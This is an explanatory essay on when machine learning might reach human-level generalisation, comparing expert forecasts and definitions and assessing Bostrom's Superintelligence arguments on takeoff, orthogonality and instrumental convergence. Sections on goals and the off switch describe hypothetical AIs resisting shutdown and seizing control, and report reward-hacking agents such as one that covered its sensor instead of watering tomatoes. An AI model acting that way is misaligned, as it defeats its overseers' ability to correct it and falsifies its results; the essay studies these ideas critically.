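# Whether and when machine learning will reach human-level generalisation, and the dispute over AI agency

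## The question, its terms and the three books

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer has written out in full. It underlies image recognition, machine translation, chatbots and most other current AI products. Researchers disagree about whether and when machine learning will produce systems that can handle as wide a range of new problems as people can. They also disagree about whether such systems would be agents, meaning systems that act on their surroundings to pursue a goal.

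Predictions of when AI will reach human level differ by more than a century. In *Architects of Intelligence*, the futurist Martin Ford (2018) asked leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Two of them let him publish their names with their answers. Ray Kurzweil, an author then directing a language project at Google, expected it around 2029. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), guessed 2200. The other sixteen guesses, all anonymous, fall in between.

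Both men had spent decades in or around the field, so ignorance of it cannot explain a gap of 171 years. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about the facts, above all how far existing methods can go. Some of it may come from the wording, because two people answering the question could easily have had different machines in mind. Ford treated "human-level AI" as more or less the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a true thinking machine. His examples were HAL from *2001* and Mr. Data from *Star Trek*.

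### Training, testing and generalisation

Ford explains training with photographs of dogs. A developer collects many thousands of pictures, labels each one "Dog" or "No Dog", and feeds them to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Every connection has a numerical weight. When the network gives a wrong label, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained in much the same way, but to predict the next word of a text, so the word that actually comes next serves as the label.

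Good performance on the training pictures proves little, because a large enough network can memorise them. Developers therefore hold some pictures back as test data and score the network on those. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and a test score is the usual measure of it.

Test data normally come from the same source as the training data. In statistical terms, both are samples from one distribution, P, and the test score estimates how often the system would err on further cases from P. It does not estimate the error rate on cases from another distribution, Q. Doing well on cases from Q, which differ in kind from the training data, is called out-of-distribution generalisation. A product used outside the laboratory will usually have to handle some cases from Q.

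*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports what a commercial image-labelling service returned for three photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, the top label was "Cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. For a third photograph, also taken by the sea, the closest label was "Mammal". Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a system that treats grass as evidence of a cow will score well on any test set of ordinary cow photographs, and the score won't reveal the mistake.

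Three photographs are too few to show how common the problem is, so Beery and colleagues built a controlled test using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes in front of them. The background at each camera hardly changes. They chose 20 cameras in the American Southwest, where the species are much the same from site to site, and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them. They then tested it on pictures taken by those ten cameras on other days and by nine cameras not used in training. The classifier misidentified 19 percent of animals at the familiar sites and 41 percent at the new ones.

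The background's share of this is less clear than the cow pictures suggest. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to a box around the animal, the error fell sharply, to 8 percent at familiar sites and 20 percent at new ones, but it was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Cropping removes most of the scenery but leaves differences in lighting, camera type and camera angle. The overall mix of species was similar at both sets of sites, and Beery and colleagues think it probably does not account for the loss.

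Contest organisers have since changed how they test. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), the yearly wildlife-recognition contests from 2018 onwards split their data by camera, so no image from a test camera appears in training.

The weakness also appears in models newer than those of 2018. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) took CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, and trained it further on camera-trap pictures from Africa. It identified 84.77 percent of African test images correctly, but only 16.17 percent of American ones. This test is harder than the Caltech one because the species change along with the scenery, so the two drops should not be compared directly. They add that CLIP tends to lose some of its breadth when fine-tuned, so part of the failure may come from the fine-tuning rather than the original model. Their own system,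 which adds written descriptions of the animals to the images, improved accuracy on the American images, so better design can narrow the gap, at least in this case.

People can generalise much further than from one camera to another. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told Ford that someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do. He thought that this ability depends on understanding cause and effect, and that machines lacked that understanding. Human-level generalisation here means handling unfamiliar tasks across domains about as well as people do, from comparable experience. The amount of experience matters because a system that has processed a large share of the internet may do well on a task because it has already seen similar ones. This is one reason the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system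 acquires new skills.

### Three definitions of human-level AI

Generalisation is hard to ask about in a questionnaire, so researchers who survey experts on when human-level AI will arrive have mostly defined it by the work it could do.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom thought "human-level intelligence" too elusive and likely to provoke resistance, so they coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and defined it by behaviour. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, kept the term for its own poll but refined the definition, as its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. The refined definition appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Ten years after the AI Impacts poll, the Forecasting Research Institute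 asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a question about AGI and published the wording in LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Source | Term | Work covered | Standard of performance | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | None |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | Every task, except where being human is itself an advantage | Better than human workers, without human help | Cheaper than human workers |
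| LEAP | AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labour |

A system with a robot body that could do 80 of every 100 occupations as well as the average person in each would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would fail LEAP's, because an average accountant is well below the top tenth of accountants, and because some of the 20 occupations it couldn't do would be desk jobs. It would also fail the AI Impacts definition, because it would be no better than the workers it replaced. If it cost ten times a human salary to run, that alone would rule it out under both the LEAP and AI Impacts definitions. An expert could therefore reasonably expect this system in 2035 and one that meets LEAP's definition decades later, without contradicting themselves.

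The definitions also do not form a simple scale from easy to hard. A program with no body could meet LEAP's definition but not that of AI Impacts, whose "every task" includes physical work such as laying bricks.

Each definition also leaves something unclear. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have said what "most" meant. A machine might master most professions but not the few that employ most workers, or the reverse. One expert wrote to them that they could not say what a "typical human" was, which is a fair complaint, since a typical surgeon can perform surgery and a typical human cannot. AI Impacts had to tell its respondents to set aside jobs such as jury service and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", in the wording reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), meaning that they should consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether any employer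 had bought them. LEAP asked its panellists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A footnote to the same post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile.

A more basic problem is that none of these definitions mentions generalisation. A company could in principle meet Müller and Bostrom's, or LEAP's, by training a system extensively on one occupation after another. The system would do those jobs well because its training data had covered them, but it might fail at a newly invented job. A bright school-leaver, by contrast, picks up unfamiliar tasks quickly but would not rank in the top tenth of any profession. Success at existing jobs is therefore only indirect evidence of human-level generalisation,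 and the more closely the training resembled the jobs, the weaker that evidence is.

AGI is the loosest of the terms. It usually means a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but usage varies so much that writers have to define it each time. In September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its Astra model and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* described how the term's meaning had shifted. In the 1990s it was used by a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when the rest of the field had given up on the idea. Musser finds that many people now use it for something well above human ability.

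Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but not very good. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, disagreed. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet, and would learn better than a person after reading far less. Agüera y Arcas judges a system by the range of tasks it can attempt, while Bach also considers how much data it needed to learn.

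### Why agency enters the debate

A general system could in principle remain a tool, meaning AI that answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals of its own in the world. Many of those who worry about advanced AI expect otherwise. In *Possible Minds*, an essay collection edited by Brockman (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell fears superintelligent machines with badly specified objectives and a strong motivation to keep themselves running to achieve them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in the same book, thinks people need "intelligent tools", not artificial conscious agents, which assumes that the choice is still open. Others reject the language of agency for AI altogether. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, argues that it makes no sense to say algorithms act in the world as living beings do, even with a robot body attached. Birhane (2021),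 in *Automating Ambiguity*, denies that AI systems understand or intend anything, and maintains that machines always depend on human labour and are never fully autonomous. If Russell is right, the arrival of general ability also starts a problem of control, whereas on Jaeger's and Birhane's view responsibility stays with the people who build and use the software, however capable it becomes. Definitions of an agent also differ, and some allow for degrees of agency.

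### The three books

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was published by Oxford University Press in 2014. The book is a single sustained argument about what would happen if machines came to far exceed human intelligence, and how people might keep the outcome from being disastrous. By superintelligence Bostrom means an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, a much higher standard than any of the three definitions in the table. The poll of experts was partly a by-product of the book, since Müller and Bostrom told the people they invited that the results would go into it.

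Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, published by Packt in November 2018, collects interviews with 23 people. Ford spoke to them between February and August of that year, nearly always for an hour or more, and each could revise the edited transcript. He asked everyone about the effect of AI on jobs and the economy, the path to human-level AI, and the risks. He interviewed Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the three researchers who did most to sustain neural network research when it was out of fashion, as well as people he calls agnostics or critics of the method, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He included Bostrom because he wanted the worry about losing control of AI to get balanced coverage.

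The book's main strength is its interviewees' first-hand knowledge of the technology, but relying on insiders also limits it as a sample of opinion. Ford admits that his selection was subjective, and seven of the 23 interviewees worked or had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet.

*Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI* was first published in 2019, though later works often date it to 2020. Its editor is John Brockman, the literary agent who founded the online salon Edge, not Greg Brockman of OpenAI. He asked 25 people to respond to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener had warned that a machine able to learn and to make decisions based on what it had learned need not make the decisions people would have made or would accept. The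 essays are about the dangers AI might now pose to humankind.

Brockman chose contributors from a much wider range of fields than Ford did. They include the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Alison Gopnik, the geneticist George Church, the historian Peter Galison and the gallery director Hans Ulrich Obrist. Several write more about art or Wiener's ideas than about the prospects of machine learning. The collection is therefore better evidence of the range of arguments than of what specialists expect.

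*Possible Minds?*, a review published by Edge in May 2019, counts only three experts who appear in both books. According to the contents lists, they are Russell, Brooks and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation. In their essays for Brockman, Russell writes about machines with the wrong objectives, and Pearl about learning systems that work most of the time but leave their users with no idea what went wrong when they fail. Although Brooks gave Ford the latest date of all, he writes that the situation is already more complex than Wiener foresaw, and that he fears it is more pernicious than anything Wiener imagined.

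## Bostrom's case for preparing before the date is known

In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that he was not arguing that a big breakthrough in AI was near, or that anyone could predict its date precisely. He thought it somewhat likely that such a breakthrough would come this century. Readers often misunderstood him, as Brundage complained in his review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*.

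Bostrom argues that human-level machines are likely enough this century to take seriously, and that the step from there to superintelligence could happen too quickly for people to work out a response during it. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would stop anyone from replacing it or changing that goal, so people would probably get only one attempt. He concludes that people have to solve the problem of control before such a machine exists, even though nobody knows how long they have.

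The book opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls first. The elder bird replies that finding an egg will be hard enough and that they can think about taming afterwards. Most of the flock flies off to search, and the few who stay behind discover how difficult it is to study owl-taming without an owl. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle, but he does not answer the elder's objection, and he gives it more weight in his latest work on timing than he did in the book.

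### The routes to superintelligence

Bostrom looks at five routes to superintelligence. Two are machine-based, namely AI and whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy of it as software). The other three are biological enhancement of people, implants that link brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. Having several routes raises the chance that at least one works, but he doubts that the three non-machine routes could be quick. Genetic enhancement, for instance, has to wait for children to grow up, and all current efforts to make organisations more efficient raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

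Bostrom had no blueprint for AI and wrote that he would not have published one if he had. But he thought the ability to learn would have to be part of the core design. That idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

A common argument that AI can reach human level is that evolution produced human intelligence blindly, so engineers, who can look ahead, should manage it much faster. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec thought the argument justified great confidence. Bostrom accepts only that evolution shows the problem has a solution and puts an upper limit on how hard it is. He thinks that limit may lie far above what engineers can do. Engineers have matched birds at flying, but their attempts at self-repair and immune defence lag far behind nature's.

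He also estimated the computing power needed to rerun the relevant part of evolution. The world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and he raised the figure to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. Even a very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations a second, so simulating all of them in real time would take 10²⁸ calculations a second. The simulation would also have to cover the hundreds of millions of years over which nervous systems evolved. He concluded that this method was far out of reach, so an AI would have to come from better ideas rather than from repeating evolution.

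Brain emulation would probably give more warning than AI. If researchers managed to emulate an insect's brain, and later a mouse's, they could judge fairly well how far they were from emulating a human one. AI may have no comparable milestones. Bostrom thinks it entirely possible that AI researchers will seem lost until an unexpected breakthrough shows that they were only a few steps from the goal. People who wait to prepare until human-level AI looks close may therefore get little or no warning.

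Bostrom thought the experts he had polled gave too little weight to the possibility that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100. But he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence arriving soon after human-level AI.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom calls this transition the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult with the information and tools available in developed countries, and ends when the machine's abilities vastly exceed those of all humanity combined. When a takeoff begins and how long it lasts are separate questions, so someone could consistently believe that it is a century away and will last only a week.

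In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, governments could negotiate treaties and researchers could try one approach after another. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would leave time to use existing institutions but not to develop new ones. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, people could do little beyond what they had arranged in advance. Bostrom concedes that fast and moderate takeoffs have no precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades or longer. He still thought a slow takeoff improbable, and he analyses the question with a formula:

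Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. Recalcitrance can change as the work proceeds, just as a jigsaw puzzle is easy at first, with the corners and edges, then gets harder, and becomes easy again when few pieces are left.

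An invented example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. A machine at human level has an intelligence, *I*, of 100, and its engineers supply 10 units of design effort a year. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the machine gains 10 points a year. If recalcitrance falls as the machine improves, at 100 ÷ *I*, each gain makes the next one easier, and if it rises, at *I* ÷ 100, each gain makes the next one harder. In the last two columns of the table, the machine does the design work itself, with effort equal to a tenth of its own intelligence. That effort also starts at 10 units a year but grows as the machine improves.

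| Recalcitrance | Engineers' effort, after 10 years | Engineers' effort, after 20 years | Machine's own effort, after 10 years | Machine's own effort, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 | 300 | 272 | 739 |
| Falling | 272 | 739 | Infinite | – |
| Rising | 173 | 224 | 200 | 300 |

If recalcitrance falls and the machine works on improving itself, it reaches 200 points after five years and 1,000 after nine, and the formula gives infinity at ten. No real machine could do that, so the model must break down before then. Self-improvement does not produce an explosion by itself, however. If recalcitrance rises, a machine that improves itself gains only 10 points a year, no faster than human engineers working against constant recalcitrance.

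Bostrom therefore needs reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, and he gives several. Programmers might lack only one key insight, and finding it would take the machine from below human level to far above it. A system might also contain a general reasoner that is worse than its specialised parts, so improving the reasoner would make no visible difference until it overtook them. People may also misjudge the scale of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Bostrom quotes, thinks they place a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of it, although the two are almost indistinguishable on the scale of possible minds. Finally, a machine that understood text as well as a person could read far faster, and its owners could give it more hardware.

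Bostrom also expects design effort to grow. Success would attract people and money, and after a point he calls the crossover, the machine would improve mainly through its own work.

One participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of this chapter on the forum LessWrong, found the case for a fast takeoff weak, arguing that developers would use extra hardware and the text of the internet as soon as these helped, so the easy gains would probably be gone before a machine reached human level. Large language models support the part of this objection about text, because their developers trained them on a large share of the internet at an early stage. Another comment was that the hidden reasoner and the misread scale show how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to think that it will be low.

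A participant who defended Bostrom replied that a machine with superhuman speed and memory would surpass people as soon as the quality of its thinking matched theirs. This reply does not depend on the machine having unused resources, so the objection doesn't refute it. But it shows only that the machine would be ahead of people when it arrived, not that it would then keep improving quickly.

Exponential growth may not be enough either. In a post, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, rules out growth faster than exponential and notes that a savings account paying 1 percent grows exponentially without making anyone rich. It considers Moore's law the best historical comparison for machine intelligence, with computing power growing by 60 percent a year. At that rate a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years, which is quick by historical standards but long enough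 to change course more than once.

All of these arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity, which many critics reject. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he neglects the question of what intelligence is. In the LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether a computer is twice as clever as another if it works out twice as many square roots in the same time, or cleverer by a fixed amount if it can forecast the weather a certain number of days further ahead. If each doubling of computing power added one day to the forecast, steady doubling would look exponential when measured in square roots and linear when measured in days of forecast, so whether progress counts as an explosion would depend on the measure.

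Bostrom has a partial answer. He calls his formula qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms, and his definition of superintelligence compares machines with people domain by domain, so it needs no overall score. The danger he describes would be just as real if a machine were far better than people at engineering and strategy but no better at poetry. His claim about speed is harder to defend, because different abilities could improve at different rates, and those that depend on practical experience or slow experiments might hold back the rest.

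These objections seem strong enough to defeat Bostrom's conclusion that a takeoff would likely be explosive. But they do not defeat the weaker claim that a takeoff lasting months or a few years is possible, which is enough to justify preparing early.

### Goals, resources and the off switch

Bostrom argues that people can't count on a superintelligence to treat them well, which makes speed matter more. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction and planning, which can serve one goal as well as another. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a harmful goal is likely, but it does mean that nobody should expect a machine to become kind just because it becomes more intelligent.

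Bostrom's best-known illustration, which he repeated in his 2018 interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, is a machine that runs a paperclip factory. While the machine is fairly dumb, every improvement pleases the factory's owner. Once it is clever enough, it finds that it could make far more paperclips by taking control away from people and converting the whole planet into paperclips. It does not act out of hatred or resentment. Bostrom told Ford that almost any other goal would lead to the same problem if its designers specified it carelessly and the machine truly maximised it.

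The example relies on instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims are useful for reaching a wide range of final goals, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, better technology, improving one's own intelligence, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. A machine can't make paperclips after someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. The same would be true if its goal were curing cancer or proving theorems.

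Ford asked why a superintelligence couldn't change its goals, as people do. Bostrom answered that it would judge any change by the goals it already had. A machine that wants paperclips can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason not to change. He conceded that a machine at roughly human level might scramble its own goals by accident while trying to improve itself.

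The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. And even agents that seek some power may not seek so much that humanity permanently loses control, which the argument for catastrophe requires.

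Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical version of Bostrom's idea in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with several possible states, and that shutdown and each state in the room carry some reward. If the rewards are shuffled among all these states, the highest will land in the room more often than on shutdown, because the room has more states. Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this and inferred that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. They conjectured that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

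Thorstad has two main replies. First, he argues that developers do not choose an agent's values by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and swapping those numbers doesn't show how easily he could have become a robber. Training likewise pushes a machine towards some values and away from others. Second, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now go there. Developers would then have an easy way to keep agents harmless, unless this conclusion is absurd, in which case predicting behaviour by counting states is absurd too.

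He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people may not keep an agent's options open, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad's replies seriously weaken the theorem as evidence about real machines. But there is still reason to worry without it, because training can instil the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He answers that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

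That test is weak evidence because it shows only that the model knows the right answer, not what it would do with the power to act. Thorstad himself notes that a machine that intended to disempower people would not announce it. He also asks his opponents to prove more than they need to, that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. If people get only one attempt, as Bostrom fears, one such agent could be enough.

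Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of goals advanced machines will have. Bostrom told Ford that humans are "a mess", with different parts of the mind pulling in different directions, and he expected capable machines to be more stable. Thorstad's bank example works because human goals are mixed. Thorstad's doubts also apply to machines if they have similarly mixed values, but Bostrom's reasoning is much harder to reject if they maximise a single goal.

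### What depends on a date

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence, if they hold for capable agents at all, would hold whenever such agents were built. The argument about takeoff concerns how long it would last, not when it would start. Only the claim that human-level AI has a real chance of arriving this century involves a date, and only a rough one.

Bostrom's case for preparing now also depends on preparation taking a long time. Suppose that learning to control a superintelligence takes 30 years of research, and the chance of human-level AI within 30 years is one in ten. Anyone who waits for a firmer forecast before starting then accepts at least a one-in-ten chance of being unready. If the research took two years and everyone could count on two years' warning, waiting would add almost no risk. The likely date of human-level AI therefore matters a good deal for how much to spend on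 preparation and how soon, even though the dangers themselves do not depend on it.

One natural objection to preparing now is that nobody knows what the machine will look like, so safety researchers could spend decades on a design that no one builds. Bostrom's book supports this objection in the case of a slow takeoff, where he writes that better solutions would gradually appear and make most earlier preparations obsolete. He thinks early work matters most if the takeoff is fast, because there would be no time to do it later.

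In the interview with Ford, Bostrom said he wanted more researchers working on the technical problem of control. He saw no need yet to regulate superintelligence, because it wasn't clear what governments could usefully do, and he worried that involving them too early might encourage an arms race. He gave no date for human-level AI, but said progress had been faster than he expected. In the book he had written that, if recent trends continued, a program might beat the best human Go player in about a decade. It happened two years after publication, partly because the AI company DeepMind put talented people and a lot of computing power into that one game, a decision that a forecast based on past trends could not have anticipated.

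Bostrom's most recent work on timing is a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It contains no forecast either, and works through cases in which AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away. Bostrom considers when people should launch a superintelligence, judging only by the interests of those alive now. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day.

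In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

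This figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out everyone who might live in future. The 2014 book treated protecting humanity's long-term future as the chief moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that any decision about the best overall timeline would have to include other important factors.

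The paper's more detailed models allow for waiting, and there Bostrom takes up the elder sparrow's point. Before AGI exists, he expects only moderate progress on safety, because researchers have no AGI to test. Once they have one, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. For many settings of the models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. For some of these settings, it is even better to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

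Bostrom then adds safety tests to the model. A system fails each test with the same probability that it would cause a catastrophe, so one with a 20 percent risk passes each test four times out of five. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He concludes that planners need a policy for responding to test results, rather than a launch date fixed in advance.

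This partly agrees with the view that serious safety work has to wait for the real machine, but it depends on somebody being able to hold that machine back for months without losing control of it. Nobody could do that in the fast takeoff Bostrom described in 2014. Competition could also prevent a pause. He had told Ford that he wanted the first developer of a superintelligence to be able to stop for six months, or even a couple of years, to check its systems, but that in a tight race whoever spent the least effort on safety would win.

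## The case that human-level AI is near

Many of the people who build AI systems think human-level AI is close, though Bostrom's case for preparing early doesn't depend on that. Two of these people gave Ford their reasons in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Kurzweil and Hassabis in 2018

In 1989 Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive between about 2019 and 2039, and in 1999 he settled on 2029. In *Architects of Intelligence* he describes a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. Under their rules the judge has hours rather than minutes, because a program might get through a short conversation with simple tricks.

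Kurzweil argues mainly that people underestimate exponential growth. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, after seven years, scientists had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics said the rest would take centuries. Kurzweil replied that the work was almost done, because the total was doubling every year and seven doublings turn 1 percent into more than 100. The project finished seven years later. He told Ford that the computation available for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had been doubling every three months, and that software was also improving exponentially. In his view, experts who expected human-level AI to take a century were either assuming linear progress or judging the whole field by how hard they found their own problem.

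However, the sequencing of the genome was easier to forecast than human-level AI, because researchers knew roughly how long the genome was and could work out how many doublings remained. Nobody knows what fraction of human-level intelligence machines had in 2018, or have now.

Kurzweil also had to explain how machines would manage with less data, since deep learning then had the motto "Life begins at a billion examples". One answer was to let machines generate their own. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Kurzweil thought the same approach would work in mathematics, because the axioms of number theory are no more complicated than the rules of Go. His other answer was to copy the structure of the neocortex, which he pictured as about 300 million small modules, each recognising one pattern, in a hierarchy that lets people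 carry what they learn from one domain to another. He expected a similar hierarchy, with deep learning inside each module, to be enough for AGI.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, gave Ford no date. He favoured reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens those that work. Researchers had long used it only on toy problems, until DeepMind combined it with deep learning and scaled it up to Atari video games and Go. Hassabis expected it to scale further because the brain uses a form of it. Dopamine neurons track the difference between the reward an animal predicted and the one it got, and the brain strengthens its connections accordingly. Because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, he concluded that reinforcement learning was probably sufficient "once you scale it up enough".

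Ford objected that children seem to learn mostly by watching and exploring. Hassabis agreed that they learn in several ways and that machines would need all of them, but suggested that curiosity might be a kind of reward, since novelty also releases dopamine.

Hassabis's argument from the brain has the same weakness as the argument from evolution. It shows that reinforcement learning can be part of a general intelligence, but not how much scale is enough or how much the brain relies on inherited structure. He acknowledged that DeepMind was "a long way" from abstract concepts, language understanding, the symbol manipulation that older AI systems could do, and transfer learning (using knowledge from one domain in a new one).

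### What the laboratories say now

In 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. According to R&D World, he expected it within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form. It would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, but would be much better at some than at others. He said new releases had gone from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and described a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time and got a solution in 12 hours.

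Brockman's percentages are impressions, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. "70 to 80%" also doesn't imply a date, because the remaining work could contain the hardest problems. Progress can speed up too: in Kurzweil's account of the genome project, the work was halfway to completion when only 1 percent was done. Brockman described essentially one model handling speech, images and text, whereas Kurzweil's design is a hierarchy of small modules, so if Kurzweil is right about 2029, it may be for a different reason from the one he gave.

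Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and said AGI had already arrived. He meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Google DeepMind's researchers are more guarded. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, write in *From AGI to ASI* that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less", but they also think that current methods might reach their limits by the end of this decade. The case for an early date therefore has to rest on the trends behind these statements, chiefly scaling laws, the length of task that models can complete, and the use of AI in AI research.

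### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates the resources that go into training a model to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A certain and correct prediction has a loss of zero, and a confident mistake has a large one. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that average loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, meaning more calculations in training. A common form of the law is:

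L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, *A* is a constant, L∞ is a floor below which loss cannot go, and α sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues assumed no floor and put α at about 0.054. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), cutting it by about 11 percent. A model with an average loss of 2 typically gives the right word a probability of about 14 percent. Cutting the loss to 1.78 raises that probability to about 17 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

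These are small gains for a lot of computing, but compute has grown very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for the same money, investment in it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If the law held, loss would fall by about 11 percent a year, and by 29 percent over three years.

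The exponent may not stay the same, though. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports different exponents from fits to a single set of training runs. A curve without a floor gave 0.044, and a curve with a floor gave 0.065. Splitting the curve in two gave 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones, which means ten times the compute would cut the loss by 23 percent for small models but 7 percent for large ones. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected it to break down eventually, because at very large scales their formula for compute predicts a lower loss than their formula for data allows.

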